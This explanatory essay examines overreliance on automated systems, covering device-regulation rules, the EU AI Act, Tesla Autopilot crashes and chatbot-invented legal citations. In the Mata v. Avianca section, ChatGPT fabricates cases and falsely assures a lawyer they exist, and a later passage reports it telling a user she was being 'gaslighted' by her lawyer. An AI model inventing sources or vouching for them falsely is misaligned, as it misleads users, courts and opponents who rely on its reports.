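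The label "use error" can be accurate and still mislead. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* argues that recording incidents this way can gradually make them look like individual failings, even when the interface, the workflow or pressure from the organisation shaped what the person did. This can happen without anyone explicitly assigning blame, because the category draws attention to the visible act. IEC's definition was meant to direct engineers to the design, so using the term as a final explanation in an incident database defeats its purpose.

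The FDA also considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine, and advises manufacturers to give more weight to how severe the harm could be. For AI products, the acceptance rate may be unknown at launch, but a manufacturer can still work out that a tenfold overdose would be far worse than a badly worded reminder, and design accordingly.

### Can the clinician check the recommendation?

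In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, and so is not subject to FDA's device requirements, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must display or analyse medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must be intended to support health professionals or give them recommendations. Finally, it must let them independently review the basis of a recommendation, because the maker must not intend them to rely primarily on it.

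The fourth condition is close to a legal definition of appropriate reliance. If a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic and shows the patient's kidney results, the guideline it applied and any values missing from the record, a doctor can follow the reasoning and disagree. If it displays only "reduce dose", she has to trust it or work out the dose herself. Software for patients, such as an app that answers parents' questions about fever medicine, doesn't qualify under this provision however well it explains its advice, because the law refers to health professionals.

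In its September 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, FDA took automation bias into account in the test. The agency reasoned that people are more likely to rely too much on software when it gives one specific answer instead of a list of options, and when they have little time to consider anything else. It therefore treated software that gave a specific directive, or supported time-critical decisions, as failing the test. It also advised developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation.

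In January 2026 FDA replaced that guidance and relaxed its position on single answers. It said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the test. There is a good case for this, since adding poor options to a list would help nobody. But the software may be wrong that only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees no alternative has one less cue to notice the error.

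The test also depends only on what a clinician can review, so it doesn't ensure that she actually checks. The students in Skitka's study had the correct reading in view and mostly followed the wrong directive anyway. Doctors may do better, and researchers have tested them separately.

### What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea to AI systems in general. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The main duties based on this definition apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many AI medical devices and systems used for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring.

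Suppose a hospital buys high-risk software that suggests drug doses. The software suggests twice the right dose, and a nurse gives it. Under the Act, the company that sold the software is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, covering both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider should therefore have considered before the sale that hurried nurses might accept doses without reading them. As with medical devices, the provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before relying on information and training. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which covers the wrong dose itself.

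Article 14 covers the moment when the nurse looks at the screen. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware that they may over-rely on the output. Statutes rarely recognize the problem this directly, but the remedy is modest, since Skitka's students over-relied on their aid despite a warning. A provider could satisfy much of this wording with a training slide and never measure how many wrong doses nurses accept. Article 9 does require testing against metrics that the provider has defined in advance, and an acceptance rate could be one of them, although the text doesn't say so.

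Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions, monitor its operation, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the nurse has 30 seconds per patient, or her manager reprimands her for overriding the software, the hospital may have breached this duty even though the software met every requirement. Time pressure and reprimands are organisational causes, which Kahn and colleagues separated from the user and the technical design.

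The father gets much less from these articles. Someone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer, so he has no duties under Article 26, but nobody supervises him either. A general chatbot also may not be high-risk, because that classification depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. If the provider says the chatbot is not for medical advice, that statement may help keep it outside Articles 9 and 14, even if many parents ask it about doses.

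The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Who pays after the harm

The AI Act sets duties for companies but gives an injured person no claim for damages. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, provides that claim, and member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while older ones stay under the 1985 directive. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove negligence.

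The directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A father who follows an AI system's confidently worded answer at three in the morning seems to be in a similar position.

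A court considers a product's labelling and instructions when it decides how safe people could expect the product to be, but according to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A line under the chat window saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would therefore be part of the evidence, but it would not settle the case.

An injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate their compensation. If the father had taken the doubled dose himself, the company could argue that he hadn't read the bottle, much as a carmaker may argue to an American jury that a driver was inattentive. But the child was hurt, and the father appears to be a third party in relation to her. Under the directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, though national law may let the company recover part of the money from him.

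A chatbot company could also argue that a wrong dose is information, which the new directive's preamble says is not a product. It could cite a 2021 case at the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper column. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The child's lawyers would reply that the software generated the number, and that software is defective if it does this badly. Their argument seems stronger, because nobody at the company wrote the number and the software's function was to produce it, but the directive does not settle the point.

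The AI Act can help a claimant indirectly. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A provider that ignored automation bias when designing a high-risk system might then face this presumption, which it could try to rebut.

### How far foreseeability reaches

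Manufacturers can reasonably object that people do many different foolish things, and almost any of them looks predictable after an accident. Johner Institute even says that an act that has happened once would have to count as reasonably foreseeable. That standard might work for a blood glucose meter. But if a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, they will probably show nearly every kind of bad judgment within weeks, and the standard would make its maker answerable for all of it. The maker might respond by having the chatbot refuse every medical question, including the many it would have answered correctly.

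Johner's reading is stricter than the definition itself. "Readily predictable human behaviour" suggests a pattern, and a single odd incident is hardly a pattern. More importantly, a manufacturer that foresees a misuse does not have to do everything possible to prevent it. ISO requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the level, and it accepts that some risk will remain. IEC requires only what the manufacturer could reasonably do through the interface. Article 9 of the AI Act covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. In a liability case, the claimant still has to prove a defect, and showing that somebody could have predicted the accident is not enough.

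These limits work best when a product has a definite purpose. A scalpel maker can say what the scalpel is for, and experimental nerve surgery is clearly something else. A general chatbot is for answering questions, so a question about fever medicine looks like ordinary use, not misuse. If the company's terms of service exclude medical advice, the father's question does become misuse in the sense of Article 3(13). That misuse is still foreseeable, because a company that keeps records of conversations can count how many parents asked about doses last month.

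## Driver assistance and the inattentive driver

Carmakers keep driving logs much as a chatbot company keeps conversations, and in the United States accident investigators, a regulator and a jury have seen those logs. The best-known cases involve Tesla's Autopilot, which combines two features. One holds a set speed and slows down behind other cars, and the other, Autosteer, keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class this as partial driving automation, Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. The driver must still watch the road, know the system's limits and be ready to take over at any moment.

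That job gets harder as the automation improves. Suppose a car makes one dangerous steering error every 5,000 miles and its owner drives 250 miles a week. She will encounter an error about once every 20 weeks. On trips without an error, she can glance at her phone without harm and will notice no benefit from watching closely. The 2010 review of complacency studies found complacency when other tasks compete for attention, and a driver with a phone always has another task available.

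### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). The car was following another at about 65 mph when it reached a fork where an exit lane splits off to the left. A widening triangle of pavement not intended for traffic separated the exit lane from Huang's lane, and the line between the triangle and his lane was worn.

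Autosteer turned the car left into the triangle 5.9 seconds before the crash. Two seconds later the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so the cruise control began to accelerate towards the 75 mph Huang had set. The car hit a damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang never braked or steered away, and he died in hospital that afternoon.

None of the car's safeguards responded. Tesla had designed the collision warning and automatic brakes to recognise vehicles, not crash cushions. Autosteer checked for hands on the wheel by sensing a slight turning force, but at that speed, on a divided highway behind another car, it waited three minutes before showing its first warning. A car at 65 mph covers more than three miles in that time. The sensor had registered no hands for about six seconds before the crash. Huang's phone had a strategy game open and was using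 data at a rate consistent with play, though the NTSB could not tell whether he was holding it.

Huang knew about the fault, since four days earlier he had texted a friend that Autopilot had almost led him into the median again at the same interchange. The car's logs show that Autosteer had turned left twice before, apparently near the fork, and that each time he corrected it within two seconds with his hands on the wheel. So a long run without errors can't fully explain his inattention. He may have come to believe he could always catch the fault, but that is a guess.

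In its statement of probable cause, NTSB blamed both the car and the driver. Autosteer steered the car into the triangle because of the system's limitations, and Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. The car's ineffective monitoring contributed by making it easier for him to stop paying attention. NTSB also found that Huang would most likely have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion, which another driver had wrecked 11 days before. Tesla said the accident could only have happened if Huang "was not paying attention to the road", as quoted in The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Both accounts can be true, since the car steered out of its lane and an attentive driver would probably have corrected it.

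The NTSB can list so many causes partly because it does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It named overreliance in the probable cause of all four Autopilot crashes it investigated from 2016 to 2019. In 2017 it had asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and to find a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged. By 2020 it had rated Tesla's response to both requests unacceptable.

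### The regulator's investigation

The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has powers over safety defects. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot because of crashes at scenes with first responders. In June 2022, it widened the investigation, under the number EA22-002, to examine whether Autopilot undermined the driver's supervision.

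NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation in April 2024, covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set 489 aside, for example because data were missing, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard.
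- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver's own steering had switched Autosteer off by accident.

The first group accounted for 14 deaths. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's monitoring, so a driver could pass the check without watching the road.

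NHTSA said Autopilot's check on the driver was too weak for a system that took so much control. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. The competing systems NHTSA tested paused lane-keeping and then resumed it, which let the driver stay involved. The agency concluded that Tesla's design had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", using "misuse" in the human-factors sense.

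Like the AI incident reports, these crash files can't give an acceptance rate. They also can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that police reported in 2021. Tesla's published crash rates rest largely on the same kind of event, so they don't rule out that Autopilot made driving more dangerous. The investigation did establish that one type of avoidable crash kept recurring, and NHTSA considered that enough for a safety defect.

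In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, stating in its filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent driver misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and extra checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and signs. The trade site Teslarati reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

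On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It later told Tesla it had counted 20 crashes since the recall, 14 of them frontal collisions or cases of accidental disengagement. The remedy did not end such crashes, but a count of 20 among two million cars is weak evidence of how many it prevented unless we also know how many miles those cars drove on Autopilot.

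### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami had to divide the fault for a crash. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), a pretrial ruling on which claims and experts the jury could hear, describes the facts.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited its own speed there to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked SUV, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. It ran through the junction and hit the SUV, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

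McGee said afterwards that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He knew it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign. The plaintiffs (Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate) pointed to his other testimony that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. The two statements are compatible, because a driver can accept full responsibility for driving and still expect the car to brake if he makes a mistake. That expectation may make reaching for a phone seem safe.

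The most damaging evidence against Tesla came from the car's log. In three months, the system had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattentive driving, a penalty called a "strikeout". He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the final trip he already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have given him another. Tesla had recorded all this but had done little to restrict his use and had given him no further training.

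The plaintiffs alleged that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on a kind of road that Tesla's own manual warned against, monitored drivers' hands instead of their attention, and had automatic brakes that did not cover obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's marketing had misled McGee. This claim was weaker, since there was no evidence that he had seen the statements they objected to by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users.

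Before the trial, Tesla said the crash "was caused by a distracted driver", according to Fortune (2025), which also reported that McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs. After losing, Tesla (2025) argued in a court motion that McGee was the sole cause. It wrote that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped when the driver was telling it to go. It added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so holding Tesla liable in this case would discourage carmakers from adding such features.

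The strongest fact in Tesla's favor is that McGee had his foot on the accelerator. But both sides agreed that he had pressed it no more than 20% and that Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged. They disagreed about whether pressing it had disabled the automatic brakes. By contrast, Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported NTSB's finding that the driver in a later Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by pushing the accelerator all the way down. Tesla's broader argument about protecting other drivers depends on a crash rate that, according to NHTSA, nobody has measured reliably.

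In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). The jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had cleared Tesla, but the driver in that case was a plaintiff and had been drinking.

The jury put compensatory damages at $129 million, and Tesla owed its 33% share: $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Under the EU directive described earlier, McGee's contribution would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims, so on the same damages Tesla could have owed the full $129 million. The Florida jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla was assigned a third of the fault but owed roughly 74% of the money awarded. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement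 caps punitive damages at three times its own compensatory share, which would cut the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs read the agreement differently, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That point is weak on its own, since a party with less of the fault can still have been reckless. Tesla has a stronger argument, because Florida requires proof of a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter, and a state appeals court rejected punitive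 damages in another Autopilot case in 2025 on what Tesla calls a materially identical record.

The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

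### Which repairs would have helped?

ISO 21448, published in 2022 and known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), is a standard that car engineers use for harm that occurs when nothing has broken. It covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is inadequate for the situation, such as Autosteer losing its lane beside a faded line. The standard requires engineers to deal with that hazard whether or not the car counts as working, a question that the device definitions left open.

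The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, so engineers must consider how a driver's inattention or misunderstanding could combine with such a shortfall. It excludes feature abuse, meaning deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. Dropping a phone and reaching for it is surely foreseeable misuse. McGee's habit of parking to clear a strikeout is closer to abuse, although a designer who watched drivers for a week would probably see someone attempt it. Neither car was built to the final standard, which came out after both crashes.

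Neither Huang nor McGee crashed for lack of instruction. The manual for Huang's car contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel every time he switched it on. He had also studied the system in his spare time. McGee could describe his duties accurately. Driver instruction has a poor record in these cases, but crash files leave out everyone who heeded the warnings.

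Monitoring looks more promising if it measures the driver's engagement and has consequences for inattention. The NTSB judged force on the steering wheel to be an ineffective way to measure engagement, and the plaintiffs' experts in Miami wanted a camera that watches the driver. Cummings also thought that the 2023 recall remedy would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would have lost access to Autopilot by that day, whereas the lockout he faced delayed him by a few seconds because he could clear it by shifting gear.

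Limiting where the system works would help in some crashes but not others. The NTSB cited the lack of such limits in a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, where a truck crossed the path of a Tesla on Autopilot. Limits would have done little for Huang, because he was on a divided highway. In Key Largo, they would have kept Autopilot off, but the plaintiffs' experts accepted that the limits would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. He might also have dropped his phone in a car with no automation, though perhaps he would then have left it on the floor.

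The evidence on the effect of naming is even weaker. NHTSA argues that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, and notes that competitors generally prefer words such as "assist". A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Among two million owners, 7% would be 140,000 people. The survey does not show how many drivers would have answered differently if the system had another name.

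Tesla also changed the software after the Mountain View crash. A 2018 update improved the way Autosteer finds lanes, and another warned drivers immediately if their hands were off the wheel when the lane lines looked unusual. The second change seems especially sensible because it alerts drivers when the system is least reliable. The NTSB could not say whether either change would have saved Huang. None of these crash files or expert opinions is a trial, which would compare how often drivers look away, or crash, over similar miles with and without a given measure.

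### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person can play a similar role for an automated system. When the system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

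Tesla's public statements fit this description well. After both crashes, it pointed to the driver's inattention as a full explanation. The jury's division of fault fits less well. The jury assigned McGee two thirds of the fault, but he had a foot on the accelerator and would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. The parties agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. Elish describes blame that falls on someone who had little control, whereas McGee deserved much of his. His share of the blame also didn't shield Tesla, which received a third of the fault and had to pay most of the damages.

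Her argument is stronger if control includes the ability to stay attentive. A system that steers well for months and allows long stretches without hands on the wheel leaves the driver formally in charge but makes him worse at the job. NHTSA's finding about the mismatch is much the same. But this doesn't mean the driver has no choice, since Huang had twice caught the same error in time.

The percentages don't measure how much each side contributed to the crash, because the crash, like the doubled dose, may have required both the person's lapse and the product's fault. A jury dividing fault also judges how badly each party behaved, and its judgment depends on the period it considers. In the last five seconds, nearly all the fault appears to be McGee's, but over the preceding three months Tesla had records of 23 strikeouts and had allowed him to clear each one by shifting into park.

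## Invented citations in court filings

The Miami jury could divide the fault because it had evidence about both the driver's conduct and the carmaker's design. When a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot made up, the lawyer is normally the only party the judge can hold responsible, and so bears all the fault.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT. He had never used it before and thought it was "a super search engine".

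In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) set out what Schwartz typed into ChatGPT. His first prompt told it to "argue" that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. ChatGPT answered that this depended on the country where the lawsuit was filed, then stated that bankruptcy does pause the limit. Schwartz asked for supporting case law, then for specific holdings, then for "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. In the prompts Castel quoted, Schwartz never asked whether the argument was right.

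Schwartz, who had trusted ChatGPT, was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca checked it for style and grammar but read none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. Castel's court could not find several of them either and ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz had already looked for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. The plaintiff's lawyers then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, without saying where they came from.

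Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, the source of the citations, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. It gave the same assurance about the other cases. In May, Schwartz presented these replies as if they had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer would be false, which would mean the replies had not misled him.

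Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He did not object to the use of AI in itself. Under Rule 11, the federal rule on honesty and care in court filings, a judge who raises the matter himself must find bad faith. Castel found it largely in what the lawyers did after the warnings. Schwartz had good reason to think *Varghese* did not exist and avoided confirming it. Castel wrote that poor research alone would have been unreasonable but not bad faith. But he found that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith by signing a brief without any inquiry.

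The best-known case of overreliance on a chatbot is also about the lawyers' delay in admitting what they had done. Judge Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted it soon after Avianca's reply.

### How often it happens

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. It leaves out fake citations that no judge discussed. An entry need not involve a penalty, since some courts only issued a warning.

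The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. By its own count, there were 2,184 entries on 12 October, and 1,492 of them (68%) were from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially strong because court information is easier to get there, so the share partly reflects access to records. Separate national counts suggest that the problem is common elsewhere too. National Magazine (2026) reports 138 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. In 102 of them, the court found or presumed that AI was the cause. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British barrister's list that reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

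Of the American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers has grown quickly, from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number of cases per quarter worldwide may have peaked. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Late entries will probably reduce this decline. The total grew by 150 between Vaquill's count and Robert's article, and at most 117 of those additions were fourth-quarter decisions, so at least 33 were older. But the third quarter would need another 59 cases to match the second.

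Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the fall in cases. If he is right, engineers have done more in a few months than fines and training courses did in three years. National Magazine's Canadian figures support his view. Every institutional response there had been aimed at people, yet the count kept rising, from seven decisions in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and another 51 by mid-April 2026. But nobody has separated the effect of better models and tools from that of more careful users. More careful users would also reduce the count, because a case reaches the database only if the model invents something, the user files it and a judge remarks on it.

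Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". Whether he is right depends on how many people file AI-written documents without trouble. Two studies cited in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) found that detection software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented people. Such software makes mistakes, but even a much lower figure would mean that most AI-written filings never appear in the database, either because they were accurate or because nobody checked.

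### What judges punished in 2026

Most American judges have followed Castel's approach. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. The court had considered requiring every lawyer in the circuit to certify their use of AI, but decided against it.

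In June, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. They had filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing that AI had produced them. The judges said the penalty might have been lighter if the lawyers had disclosed this and apologized in the motion. They also told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose its source.

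*United States v. Farris*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in April, is the more interesting ruling on who should check citations. The lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research assistant sold by the owner of Westlaw, and could reasonably have expected it to work better than ChatGPT. The court said the risk of errors remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". A lawyer therefore cannot pass the duty to check to a supplier by buying a professional product.

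Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum about $110,000, though these figures mix fines with the other side's legal fees. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs for false citations in three filings.

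These records contain much less information about the software than about the lawyer. In 466 of the 587 entries, the tool is marked only as "implied" or "unidentified". Judges rarely need to identify the tool in order to punish the person who signed the filing, so readers can't tell from the decisions which products invent the most cases.

### Why a model invents a case

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Legal citations follow a strict pattern: two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model can learn that pattern well from examples, but it can't use the pattern to work out which case begins on page 1339 of volume 925. That fact is arbitrary, so the model has to have retained it from training.

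*Varghese* mixed correct form with false facts in this way. It named three real judges, but one of them belonged to a different appeals court. Its docket number belonged to an unrelated case with an immigration-style caption against the US Attorney General, and its citation in the law reports belonged to a case from Washington, D.C. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", so a lawyer who read the opening pages should have noticed something was wrong.

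OpenAI argued in 2025 that two stages of development cause such fabrications. The first is the initial training on large amounts of text. A model is most likely to get facts wrong when they appear only once in that text and can't be inferred from a pattern, such as the details of an obscure court decision. The second is the scoring of models afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is the best policy.

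Suppose a model faces 100 questions about obscure cases and has a 10% chance of guessing each one correctly. If it guesses every time, it scores about 10 and invents about 90 answers. If it admits ignorance every time, it scores zero and invents nothing, and it ranks lower. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and the model is right with probability *p*, a guess is worth on average

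*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. OpenAI proposed that tests state such a threshold openly, so that a model can gain by abstaining.

On this argument, the developers who train models and the researchers who write the tests are part of the cause. Lawyers have the opposite incentive, since a missing citation slightly weakens a brief and a fake one may end a career. The explanation comes from a company with an interest in the subject, and it does not show how much of any given fabrication comes from scoring. But the arithmetic is sound, and it gives reason to think developers could have reduced the problem without waiting for users to become more careful.

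Connecting a model to a legal database helps, though less than the marketing of some products implied. According to National Magazine, most publicly available AI tools do not search a legal database when someone asks for case law. Specialist products first retrieve documents from one and then have the model write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Hallucinations can include misdescriptions of real cases as well as invented ones, so these figures are not rates of invented citations alone.

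Newer general models seem much less likely to invent sources. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported by the journal *Nature*, that gave old prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newer models almost never cited academic work that did not exist. The analysis had not been peer reviewed and did not cover case law, where obscure decisions may be harder for models. An outside researcher also pointed out that fabricated references in published papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones. People who still use older models don't benefit from the improvement.

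### Who can check what

The rule that the professional must check suits lawyers well. They have promised the court to do it, they are paid for it, and looking up a citation takes a minute or two. The danger of invented citations is also well known by now. Schwartz had more control than the driver in Elish's moral crumple zone, because the software didn't require a quick response and he had weeks to look up the cases in a law library. Skipping the check also harms others, such as the opponent who has to search for a case that doesn't exist and the client who loses the chance of a real argument.

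Rule 11 also applies to people without a lawyer. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". That wording lets a judge expect less of a tenant fighting an eviction than of a lawyer with 30 years in court. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that people often represent themselves because they cannot get a lawyer, and describes free tools that compare citations with court records. The tenant can use these tools to check whether a case exists, but only if she knows that it might be invented.

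Checking whether the case supports her is harder than checking whether it exists. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 20% were false quotations, and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. A search of court records would catch most invented cases, and a search of the judgment's text would catch most false quotations. She lacked the skill to catch misdescriptions when she opened the chatbot, because that requires reading a judgment and understanding what the court decided.

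It seems fair, then, to hold self-represented people to the first check but not the last. Even the first would be better done by the software, which can look up every citation before displaying it. That would cover every user, including those who have never heard of hallucination. The lookup would not catch misdescribed cases or help a user whose citations are real but whose lawsuit is hopeless.

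### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* recounts the American insurer Nippon Life's allegations about Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim against the company in January 2024 and signed a release. About a year later, the insurer says, she asked her lawyer whether she could reopen the case, and he told her she could not. She then allegedly uploaded his letters to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". ChatGPT answered that she was, and she dismissed her lawyers and went back to court with its help.

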